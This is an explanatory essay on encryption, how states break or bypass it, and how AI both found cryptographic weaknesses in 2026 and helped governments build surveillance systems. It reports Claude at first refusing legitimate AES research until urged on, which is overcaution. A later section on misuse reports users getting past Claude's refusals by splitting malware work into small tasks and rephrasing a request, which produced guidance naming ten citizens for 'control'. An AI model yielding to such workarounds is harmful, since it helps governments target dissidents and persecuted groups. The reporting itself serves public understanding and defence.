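Hacking phones is expensive because it relies on unfixed software flaws, and each use risks exposing a flaw that the manufacturer can then fix for everyone. In 2024 one broker was offering $5 million to $7 million for a set of flaws that would open an iPhone. AI may lower the price. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) credits AI with "a superhuman ability to find vulnerabilities in software and to write exploits", meaning programs that take advantage of them. He thinks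 AI will probably become similarly good at writing fixes, and that it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will win. However, defenders have to get the fixes onto people's phones, and owners of old or cheap phones may never receive them.

### Infiltrating or running the service

EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging, mostly to criminals, and had about 60,000 users. In 2020 French and Dutch police got into its systems and used them to send malware to the phones. They read messages for more than two months before the company noticed and told its customers to throw their phones away. By June 2023, police in several countries had made over 6,500 arrests and seized or frozen almost €900 million.

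The FBI ran its own service. After the authorities shut down another supplier of criminals' phones in 2018, an informant offered the FBI a new product, ANOM, and distributed it through his contacts. The police secretly received a copy of every message. Criminals recommended the phones to each other, and over 12,000 of them reached more than 100 countries. In June 2021 the police announced more than 800 arrests, based on some 27 million messages.

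Both operations worked because the targets had gathered on small services that few other people used. A security service could market an app in the same way to dissidents, who would have trouble telling it from a genuine one. But taking over Signal or WhatsApp would be much harder and would expose the messages of many people unconnected to the investigation.

### Breaking the mathematics

In the Second World War, Britain used the name Ultra for the intelligence it obtained by breaking enemy ciphers, above all those of the German Enigma machine. Polish mathematicians had first broken the military Enigma in 1932, and they shared their methods with Britain and France weeks before the war. By 1945 nearly 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre.

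The Germans usually changed the machine's settings every day, and different parts of the armed forces used different settings. The codebreakers therefore had to work out each network's settings separately and start again each day. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the machines on its Atlantic submarines, and Bletchley could not read their messages for most of that year.

The codebreakers' success was useful only while the Germans didn't know about it. Before attacking a convoy they had located through Ultra, British commanders sometimes sent a reconnaissance plane over it so the Germans would blame the plane. A government that secretly broke modern encryption would face the same problem at home. If it arrested everyone whose messages it could read, people would soon guess why and change their methods. It would do better to use the ability rarely, or to find another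 explanation for each arrest.

Breaking the mathematics of an encryption system could expose far more people than spyware, because millions of devices use the same few systems. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin explains in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the NSA has recently become worried about some elliptic curves, apparently because AI companies told it about their results.

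### Storing traffic to decrypt later

A state can also record messages it cannot read yet, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". This worked for the United States, which collected thousands of encrypted Soviet telegrams during the Second World War. The Soviet system would have been unbreakable if each page of key had been used only once, but the manufacturer had printed some pages twice. American codebreakers on the Venona project worked on the telegrams until 1980 and read at least part of about 3,000 of them. The decrypted telegrams helped to identify Klaus Fuchs, who had given the Soviet Union secrets of the atomic bomb, but only after the Soviet Union had tested one.

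Text takes up very little space. If ten million people each send 100 messages a day, and each encrypted message takes up a kilobyte, a year's messages fill 365 terabytes. At $30 a terabyte, the disks cost about $11,000, which even a poor state could afford. Intercepting the messages and managing the archive would cost much more, and so would storing calls and video.

Today a state might be waiting for a large quantum computer, which could solve the discrete logarithm problem quickly, or for a mathematical discovery. *Post-quantum cryptography* uses newer public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers. Signal started adding these methods in 2023, but they cannot protect messages recorded before the change.

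Bellovin points out that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, while most people won't care who reads their shopping history by then. Dissidents' secrets fall somewhere in between. A government that decrypts the plan for a march ten years afterwards is too late to stop it, but can still identify the organisers, who may still be living under that government.

### What metadata reveals without decryption

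Many investigations can rely on metadata, such as who called whom, when and from where, without the text of any message. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata." Phone companies know which mast each phone is connected to, and internet providers can usually see which services a customer uses and when. Anyone who sees that a person called a suicide helpline at 2 a.m. can infer a lot about the caller, even without a recording. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the movements of 1.5 million phone users and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them.

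Records of contacts also quickly bring many people under suspicion. NSA analysts were once allowed to follow American phone records three steps out from a suspect. If each person has 40 contacts whom nobody else on the list shares, the first step reaches 40 people, the second 1,600 and the third 64,000. Real contacts overlap, so the total would be smaller, but one suspect could still lead to tens of thousands of people. AI can help sort such records.

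Services differ in how much metadata they keep. When a US grand jury demanded a user's records from Signal in 2016, the company could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected. Some governments want providers to keep more. India's rules require large messaging services to identify the first person who sent a given message if a court or another competent authority orders it, but not to reveal what other messages say. The orders are limited to serious offences, but these include public order offences, which a government could interpret to cover a protest.

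### How price decides who is watched

The price of breaking each key determines whether a state can read only leaders' messages or everyone's. With a budget of $1 billion, a security service can break 1,000 keys at $1 million each, enough to cover the leaders of the opposition and a number of the ruler's own generals. At $1 each, it can break a billion keys, almost three for every person in the United States.

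The cost of an attack affects how each potential protester weighs the risk of joining. If attacks are expensive, ordinary members of a large movement are fairly safe, because the state won't spend $1 million to find out what one of them thinks. Cheap attacks make joining riskier for everyone, because the police could be reading any member's messages.

The average cost per target is

*F / n + c*

where *F* is the one-off cost of developing the attack, *n* is the number of targets and *c* is the extra cost of each one. Spyware has a substantial *c*. In a price list that the *New York Times* reported in 2016, NSO charged $500,000 for installation, $650,000 for the first ten iPhones and $800,000 for a hundred more. Ten targets therefore cost $115,000 each, and 110 cost about $17,700 each. That is affordable for watching an opposition party's leadership, but at the second price a million targets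 would cost almost $18 billion.

Rigged machines and mathematical breakthroughs have a high *F* and a very low *c*, so they suit mass surveillance much better. Many servers used to share the same large public number, the equivalent of the 23 in Anna and Ben's exchange. In 2015 a group of cryptographers estimated that a machine costing a few hundred million dollars could, in a year, do most of the computation needed to attack one such number, after which decrypting each conversation would cost little. Attacking one common 1,024-bit number (about 308 digits) would have let an eavesdropper decrypt connections to around two thirds of the world's virtual private network (VPN) servers. Stronger parameters have since become standard.

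Changing keys often makes decryption more expensive if the attacker has to break each key separately. At $1,000 per key, reading a year of someone's messages costs $1,000 if she uses one key all year and $365,000 if she changes it daily. Signal regularly mixes new key exchanges into a conversation. It also deletes old keys, so someone who seizes a phone cannot use its current keys to decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

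Changing keys helps much less against an attack with a very low *c*. Breaking a billion keys at a hundredth of a cent each costs only $100,000. Changing keys also doesn't help while spyware is on the phone, because the spyware reads each message after the phone has decrypted it.

### The argument over lawful access

Police forces argue that encryption should not put evidence beyond the reach of a judge. A judge can let officers search a suspect's home, car or parcels, and the British government says the same should apply online. It also argues that elected governments and independent judges, not technology companies, should make such decisions. Britain's National Crime Agency said that reading EncroChat messages had helped it avert more than 200 threats to life. Children's organisations make a similar case for scanning. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove images of child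 sexual abuse from the internet, says the technology for matching known images is effective and protects privacy.

Most security engineers who have spoken publicly on the issue reply that they cannot build a backdoor that only honest officials can use. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning before the EU talks in December (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). Intruders have reached phone companies' wiretapping systems before. In 2004 and 2005 somebody used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's network to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024 US officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese state had broken into American phone companies and reached systems that handled court-ordered wiretaps.

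Two GCHQ officials tried to answer this objection in 2018 by suggesting that a provider could secretly add an investigator to a suspect's chat and leave the encryption intact. Critics replied that the provider would have to deceive its users about who was in the conversation, and that anyone who gained control of the provider could use the same function. The officials also argued that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew about such a scheme. EncroChat's customers had sought out a specialist service, which suggests that some would switch, but many offenders are careless and use whatever app is already on their phone.

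Scanning also affects many innocent people. If users send a billion innocent pictures a day and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000, it produces a million false alarms a day. Matching known images can be far more accurate than this, but software that looks for new images or for adults grooming children has to classify content it has no copy of. This is one reason the Parliament wanted to allow searches only for known material. The operator can also change what the software looks for, for example from abuse images to a protest leaflet.

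The comparison with searching a house leaves out how much work each search takes. Searching a house takes several officers most of a day, so even an unscrupulous government has to choose whose house to search. Once a company has built a way to decrypt everyone's messages, each additional search takes almost no work. Britain's safeguards, which include approval by judges, limit the searches for now. But a later government could weaken the safeguards and keep the ability to decrypt, much as Hitler took over the radio system that his predecessors had centralised.

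Many engineers would rather let the police hack individual suspects' phones, with a warrant, because hacking is expensive enough to force the police to be selective. But it also puts the public at risk, because the police or their suppliers must keep quiet about flaws that manufacturers could otherwise fix. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, until someone stole the tool that exploited it. In May 2017 criminals used the tool to spread the WannaCry malware, which disrupted at least 80 health service trusts in England.

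## AI codebreaking and who controls its results

The NSA knew about the flaw behind WannaCry, a mistake in one company's software, before the company did. In 2026 private companies used AI to find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption, so the US government now partly depends on those companies to learn where its own systems are vulnerable. According to anonymous sources, the NSA has asked the companies to pause this research and is considering rules that would let it see important findings first.

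### The July attacks on HAWK and AES

On 28 July the AI company Anthropic published two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. The first was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme and a candidate in a NIST competition for new post-quantum methods. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model found, developed and checked a better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The supervising researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

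Several copies of the model worked together to find an attack that exploits a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. One copy dismissed the idea as infeasible, another found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The attack recovers a key for the smallest version in about 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴, or about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK yet. Doubling the key size would restore HAWK's strength, but it would lose much of the efficiency that made it attractive.

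The second attack was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for people who already share a key. Standard AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers test it by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Mythos sped up the best attack on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. The attacker would still have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second.

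At first the model would not work on AES, on the grounds that nobody could improve on existing attacks. A researcher told it that models give up too easily on this problem, then sent three more messages over three days, mainly urging it to look for something worth publishing. The model found the central idea without technical help. Two researchers took nearly a month to check the attack.

In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) considers the HAWK attack much the more important of the two. He was worried that the model had needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough application of well-known tools than experts had managed. Green expects public-key cryptography to be more vulnerable to AI than ciphers like AES, which are deliberately messy. Public-key methods need a problem that is easy to compute in one direction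 but hard to reverse without a secret shortcut. Mathematicians know only a handful of suitable problems, and too few people have studied them to rule out better attacks.

AI could greatly reduce *F*, the one-off cost of developing an attack in the formula for the average cost per target. Bletchley Park needed thousands of people, whereas many governments and companies could afford $100,000. But only those with access to a sufficiently capable model can benefit, and Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public. A state with excellent mathematicians but no such model could fall behind a company that has one, even if the company has no spies or army.

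### The lattice papers of 30 November

In November Anthropic turned to the methods that are supposed to replace today's public-key cryptography. Most of these use *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy on squared paper, but in hundreds of dimensions it is extremely hard without a good description of the grid, which the secret key supplies. NIST's main standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, both use lattices with a repeating structure, which makes the keys shorter but gives attackers a pattern to exploit.

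One of the four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November describes how a quantum computer could exploit this structure. The difficulty of the attack would grow with key length much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of outside cryptographers, had seen the results two weeks before publication. The panel's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the attack as "galactic", meaning that it is better in theory but needs far too much computation to be practical.

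A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of length *n* and the new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × *n*². At *n* = 256, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps, which is already infeasible, and the new one takes 2¹⁰¹⁶. The new attack is faster only for keys longer than about 1,020. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the real attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the standards' lowest security level.

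The attack would also need a large quantum computer, which nobody has. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and the other three papers support the security of lattice methods. The papers therefore pose no threat to systems in use, though CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack and cannot tell whether it will ever become practical. The panel recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, using the highest security level available and combining methods based on different mathematics. Many websites already do this. Martin reports that ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, which handles connections for many websites. ML-KEM usually runs alongside an older method, so an attacker would have to break both.

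### The weaknesses nobody will describe

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers came out, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office announced in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed further discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The officials did not identify the cryptography, and they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". British officials confirmed the next day that there was an undisclosed discovery, according to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

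The NSA also published an advisory telling operators of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to move to post-quantum cryptography faster and to find and remove several older methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the guidance does not describe any of these methods as broken. On 3 December, NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and urged all organisations to adopt them faster.

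Anthropic and OpenAI gave a few more details on 5 December in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies reported them to the US government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also making it harder for customers and their own staff to use the models to attack widely used cryptography.

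Everything known about the proposed NSA rules comes from two anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters. Geo News carried the Reuters report as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). According to the sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic paused in October, and Google's work nearly stopped in November.

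The NSA is considering three restrictions. People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The NSA would also see any significant codebreaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

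Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic software library, concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that the discoveries probably broke 256-bit elliptic curves or showed them to be much weaker than cryptographers thought. These curves help secure a large share of web connections and messaging. The NSA's examples of methods to look for include nearly all elliptic curves except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521, but not RSA, an older public-key system that depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Valsorda also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum method would be a serious threat only with big progress in building quantum computers, and the NSA mentions none. Steven Bellovin reads the advisory in much the same way on SMBlog, and takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that the AI models have made no progress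 on factoring.

But the list may only repeat existing policy. The NSA stopped approving P-256, the best-known 256-bit curve, for classified systems in 2015, and Matishak and Martin note that none of the listed methods are approved for national security systems. A footnote in the advisory is better evidence for Valsorda's theory. It allows 2,048-bit RSA on some old equipment, although standard estimates rate that as slightly weaker than P-256. If the NSA were only repeating existing policy, it would have little reason to be more lenient with RSA.

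*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier has also heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 is broken. Schneier adds that cryptographers use "broken" more broadly than most people do and may apply it to an attack that is still too expensive to carry out. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories. A weakness in 256-bit curves is the most likely explanation, but no official has confirmed it or disclosed what an attack would cost.

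### How a secret weakness could become political power

If only one group knows how to break a common encryption method, it can read its opponents' plans while they still trust their phones. A governing party could use this against its rivals before an election, much as Polish authorities used Pegasus spyware. A security chief could use it against the president, or a company against a regulator investigating it. There is no evidence that anyone has done this with the weaknesses found in 2026, but outsiders could not easily tell, because eavesdropping this way leaves no trace on the phone.

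Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, US government officials and some companies know about the results. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, understands that those who know have sworn to keep quiet. Anyone who talks risks losing access to information about the most important event in their field, which makes it harder for the public to get independent advice.

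The damage depends on what kind of key the attacker can break. If Valsorda is right and the attack works on key agreement, someone who recorded messages years ago could now read them. If it also works on signatures, an attacker could impersonate a website or forge a software update. A forged signature cannot decrypt old messages, but a forged update could install spyware on many phones at once. Breaking a single company's signing key might therefore be worth $10 million, even though that would be too expensive for reading ordinary people's messages one by one.

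Valsorda suggests that the officials' phrase "immediate and widespread" could mean that few organisations can afford the attack so far. Politicians, generals and major software companies would then have more to fear than ordinary protesters, unless someone used a forged update to infect the protesters' phones.

The power to break a code lasts until other people find the weakness or the targets replace the vulnerable system. President Donald Trump's June executive order gives US agencies until 2030 to protect key agreement on their most important systems, until 2031 to protect signatures on them and until 2035 to finish the upgrade. NIST plans a faster timetable for retiring the old methods. National security systems face a deadline on 1 January 2027, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Soghoian warns that a rushed upgrade could take important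 systems offline.

A rival could find the weakness much sooner than that. Anthropic and OpenAI found theirs separately, and one of the sources told Reuters that some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. Suppose an American agency learns of a weakness and keeps it secret, a foreign agency finds it three months later, and replacement takes four years. The American agency has an advantage for three months, but for the remaining 45 months both agencies can exploit the weakness, including against Americans. The foreign agency might also miss the weakness, and the American advantage could then last for years. A general estimate of how far one country's models lag behind another's is not enough to predict when they will find a particular mathematical idea.

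Recorded messages make the delay worse. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule of thumb that data is in danger if

*x + y > z*

where *x* is how many years it must stay secret, *y* is how many years it takes to replace the encryption and *z* is how many years it takes until someone can break it. An activist who needs to protect her sources for ten years and takes two years to switch is in danger if the attack arrives within twelve years. If a weakness already exists, *z* is zero for the people who can exploit it.

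Large and well-informed organisations will probably be the first to replace their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to replace theirs in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Small charities, local newspapers and the foreign ministries of poor countries often depend on outside suppliers and may not know which encryption they use. People whose phones no longer get updates could be exposed for longest. Powerful organisations don't always have the advantage, though. Signal users have had some post-quantum protection since 2023, while armies, banks and power companies own expensive equipment that they may have to replace entirely.

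### Earlier attempts to keep cryptography secret

Britain kept Ultra secret from the public for almost thirty years after the war. Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, described it in *The Ultra Secret* in 1974, though accounts had already appeared in Poland and France. Thousands of people had kept quiet, so a secret can last even when many people know it. It helped that nearly all of them had worked for the state and that few outsiders were studying codebreaking. GCHQ later kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret, but academics made the same discovery independently within a few years.

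Those academics soon clashed with the NSA. In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, that presenting cryptographic research at international meetings could break arms export law. The NSA denied that it had told him to write. Martin Hellman of Stanford University went ahead with a conference that autumn, but on a lawyer's advice he presented his students' work himself to reduce their legal risk. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications, one of them from George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It withdrew both orders after public protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a compromise in which researchers could voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. They did not have to follow its advice, and open research on cryptography kept growing.

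The NSA's part in designing the Data Encryption Standard, the predecessor of AES, was more ambiguous than its critics realised at the time. The agency persuaded IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough, which weakened the standard because a rich government would soon be able to try every key. But IBM had also designed the standard to resist a powerful attack that academics did not publish until around 1990, and it kept the attack secret at the NSA's request.

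In the 1990s the US government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. It treated encryption software as a weapon and usually let companies export it only with keys of 40 bits or less. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break one using idle computers. Prosecutors spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann after his encryption program PGP spread abroad over the internet, then dropped the case in 1996. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, because books were exempt from the rules, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into a computer.

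Software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, argued in court that publishing code was a form of speech. The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000, after judges had ruled in Bernstein's favour. But in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak keys that the old export rules had required.

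The NSA is in a stronger position in 2026 than it was in these disputes. In 1977 it faced academics who could publish work they had done on paper, and in the 1990s anyone could copy PGP for almost nothing. Now the most capable American AI models run in the data centres of a few companies that need good relations with the government. If the sources are right, three of these companies stopped work merely because the NSA asked. But the results of the research are as easy to copy as PGP. Someone who leaves one of the companies can take the main idea of an attack with them, and no American rule can stop a foreign laboratory from looking for the same idea.

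### Should the state decide what the public learns?

In a 6 December podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called codebreaking a "huge national security issue" and argued that the government was right to decide who sees the research findings and when. There is a good argument for this, because anyone could use a published attack at once, whereas replacing the vulnerable systems takes years. Other researchers would know where to look if they learned even the name of a vulnerable system. An elected government also answers to voters and courts in a way that company executives do not. If nobody outside the companies had a say, a few executives could decide who gets to read the world's messages.

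Christopher Soghoian thinks the NSA's plan will fail because foreign AI companies will do the research that American ones cannot. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters, according to Geo News. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that the restrictions would leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Daniel Castro works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies, many of which share his view. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports opposition from both large companies and independent experts.

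OpenAI's joint statement with Anthropic is less favorable to a pause than Altman's remarks suggest. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Security clearances would also cause problems inside the companies because they employ experts from many countries. One of Reuters' sources warned that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

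HAWK is a good example of why a long pause could be dangerous. The scheme is now very unlikely to become a standard, but AI found the weakness before anyone depended on it, so nobody lost any data. Governments and companies are moving much of the world's communication to lattice methods, which have had far less scrutiny than factoring. If researchers stop attacking these methods, nobody will fix the undiscovered flaws before billions of devices depend on them.

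Many supporters of open research accept some delay in publishing attacks. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June and published it at the end of July. It gave outside cryptographers two weeks with the lattice papers. People outside the company and the government could check the work in both cases, and the public learned the details within weeks. Nobody has announced when the details of the newer weaknesses will be published, or who will decide.

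The proposal for a first look is more worrying than the delays, because the NSA's job of protecting American systems conflicts with its job of breaking into foreign ones. A weakness in a shared system helps the NSA break in only until people fix it. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws that its agencies find, but Soghoian considers it biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics. China has gone further than the NSA's reported proposal in one respect. Since 2021 it has required suppliers of networked products to report security flaws in them to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Both the NSA's proposal and China's rule give the state a chance to exploit a weakness before the public is protected from it.

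In December, the NSA publicly urged the operators of the country's most sensitive systems to replace vulnerable methods, which also alerted foreign governments, cryptocurrency investors and everyone else who uses them. This suggests that the NSA doesn't keep every weakness it learns about secret, as an agency that cared only about eavesdropping would. But secrecy would have been less valuable than usual in this case, because two private companies already knew and American systems were at risk.

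Soghoian also asks whether the NSA had found and exploited the weaknesses before the AI companies found them. Nobody without access to classified information can answer that. In 2005 the NSA urged people to switch from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015, citing quantum computers, it told those who had not yet switched not to spend much on doing so. The change could reflect honest advice updated as quantum computing advanced, or private doubts about the curves. The NSA's response to a weakness would be harder to predict if it alone knew of the weakness, or if the only company that knew had to tell the NSA first and wait for permission to tell anyone else.

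## How AI turns collected data into targets

A government that has obtained plaintext by breaking encryption, infecting phones or compelling a provider still has to find the few messages that matter. Until recently this required human readers, and no state could employ enough of them to read everything.

### What it takes to read a country's messages

East Germany built one of the densest surveillance networks in history. By 1988 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 unofficial informers, according to BStU, the German agency set up to keep its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the same number of informers for 1989. In a country of 16 million, that is one staff member or informer for every 57 people. Other estimates for informers range from 142,000 to 174,000.

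Suppose those 16 million people had each sent 50 text messages a day. An officer who read one every five seconds for eight hours could read 5,760 a day. Reading all 800 million would take about 139,000 officers, one and a half times the Stasi's entire staff.

Companies that run language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, charge by the *token*, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. At 30 tokens a message, the day's messages total 24 billion tokens. If a small model costs 10 cents per million tokens, processing them all would cost $2,400 a day, or about $880,000 a year. A large model at $5 per million would cost $120,000 a day, or about $44 million a year. To save money, a security service could use the small model to screen every message and the large one to examine only the most suspicious 1%, for about $3,600 a day.

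These prices are assumptions, and the actual cost would be higher because the model also has to produce output and may have to process earlier messages for context. But even ten times the large model's cost would be $440 million a year, compared with $2.7 billion to pay 91,015 staff $30,000 each.

### The lasting damage from the Stasi

The Stasi's informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. The Stasi preferred quiet punishments to show trials. A student it suspected might lose a university place, a worker might miss a promotion, and their relatives often got into trouble too. Officers also spread stories about people that contained just enough truth to be believable.

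*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) measured how Stasi surveillance affected people after East Germany had collapsed. East Germany's government made nearly all political decisions centrally, but each district's Stasi office chose its own methods. Similar counties on either side of a district border could therefore have very different numbers of informers. The paper compared such counties using surveys that followed their former residents for two decades.

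Where the density of informers was one standard deviation higher (a difference of more than a third of the average), people's trust in strangers was 0.1 standard deviations lower. They earned €84 a month less and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. They were also less interested in politics and less likely to intend to vote. The comparison assumes that little else changed at a district border. This is plausible because the districts had no legislative powers, but a district with a zealous Stasi chief may also have had other zealous officials.

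A machine that reads messages might do less of this damage, since nobody has to betray a friend. Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, tested this in a survey experiment with over 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance deterred civic participation, but digital surveillance was less likely to reduce the regime's legitimacy or people's trust in one another. The finding on legitimacy is less reliable than the one on trust, because students who suspect that someone is checking their answers have a reason to avoid criticizing the regime. If the results hold more widely, a ruler could use digital surveillance to deter people about as well as the Stasi did, with less harm to the economy he depends on.

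### From records to a list of names

Once police have the messages, they have to link them to other records about the same person, work out which people matter most and decide what to do about them. China's Golden Shield, a police programme planned from 1998, did a simple version of this without modern AI. Its databases held residents' photos, ID numbers, addresses and households, along with a list of people for "high-priority monitoring". Hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices scanned ID cards. According to *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020), when a blacklisted petitioner, someone with a grievance to take to higher officials, booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

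Golden Shield checked travellers against a list that officials had already drawn up. Language models can help draw up such a list, and they can write the software for the whole system. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how state agencies and their contractors used the company's Claude models for both purposes between January and July 2026.

In Mali, a single consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build Lakana 360, a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, texts and voice calls, recognises the same voice on different SIM cards and matches people to the national biometric register. It also flags anyone who uses encryption or a VPN. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant removed the court order check from the component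 that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number.

Two Iranian security units fed data into a shared system called Arman. A person's file contained their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, plus a tab labelled "action". The organisation behind one unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. That unit used Claude to help analyse 155,216 tweets and identified 39 opposition accounts to monitor.

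A Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious groups once needed many teams of analysts, but with Claude, one office produced thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan exiles and members of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. It used a standard form to record each person's scandals and anything else officials could use as leverage. In another Chinese case, a police academy student had Claude write guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean blocking their petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning, or monitoring their movements and messages.

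Most of the targets belonged to groups that these governments had persecuted for years. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI is making surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than changing whom governments target. But cheaper surveillance will probably change whom they target too, because a state that can produce thousands of investigations a month can investigate people it would once have considered too unimportant.

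### What refusals and bans achieved

Claude refused some of this work, mostly when the user openly stated a harmful purpose. It refused nine out of ten such requests from an Iranian who was developing malware to use against people in Iran. The developer got further by splitting the project into small web-development tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude also refused the two Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with much of their surveillance software.

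Claude at first declined to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest, but the user rephrased the request and got the guidance on the ten citizens. In a related case, a Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic was trying to recruit informants with access to Uyghur military units in Syria. Over many sessions, Claude drafted the operator's messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies, but it refused to help with covert interrogation or to create fake personas on a large scale.

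Anthropic banned all the accounts it linked to these operations. Lakana 360 kept running because the Malian government had installed it on its own computers with other models. Klein told Axios that other users had also moved to open models, which anyone can download and run without a supplier watching. None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. Refusing to help can therefore slow a government down, but probably can't stop one that has a competent programmer.

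These are only the cases one company detected on its own service and chose to publish, so they don't show how common the practice is. A state that runs an open model in its own data centre would not appear in such a report.

### Did surveillance strengthen the Chinese state?

Researchers know more about the effects of older systems because they can see what happened afterwards. In Xu's theory, people hide their real political views (preference falsification), so a dictator can't tell determined opponents from the mildly unhappy and has to keep everybody fairly content, for example with public services. Once surveillance lets him identify the determined opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

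Chinese counties completed their Golden Shield systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties with and without one. The first phase, which covered databases, ID scanning and internet monitoring, raised local spending on public security by 3.6% to 11.6%, depending on the estimation method. A second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. These counties then each held about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, which nearly doubled the average of 0.13. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties with surveillance, as the theory predicts.

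Across all the pilot counties, the increase is only about 66 prisoners a year. That is consistent with targeted repression, though this count excludes secret detentions and people who gave up politics because someone they knew had gone to prison. By 2017 the difference between pilot counties and the rest had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

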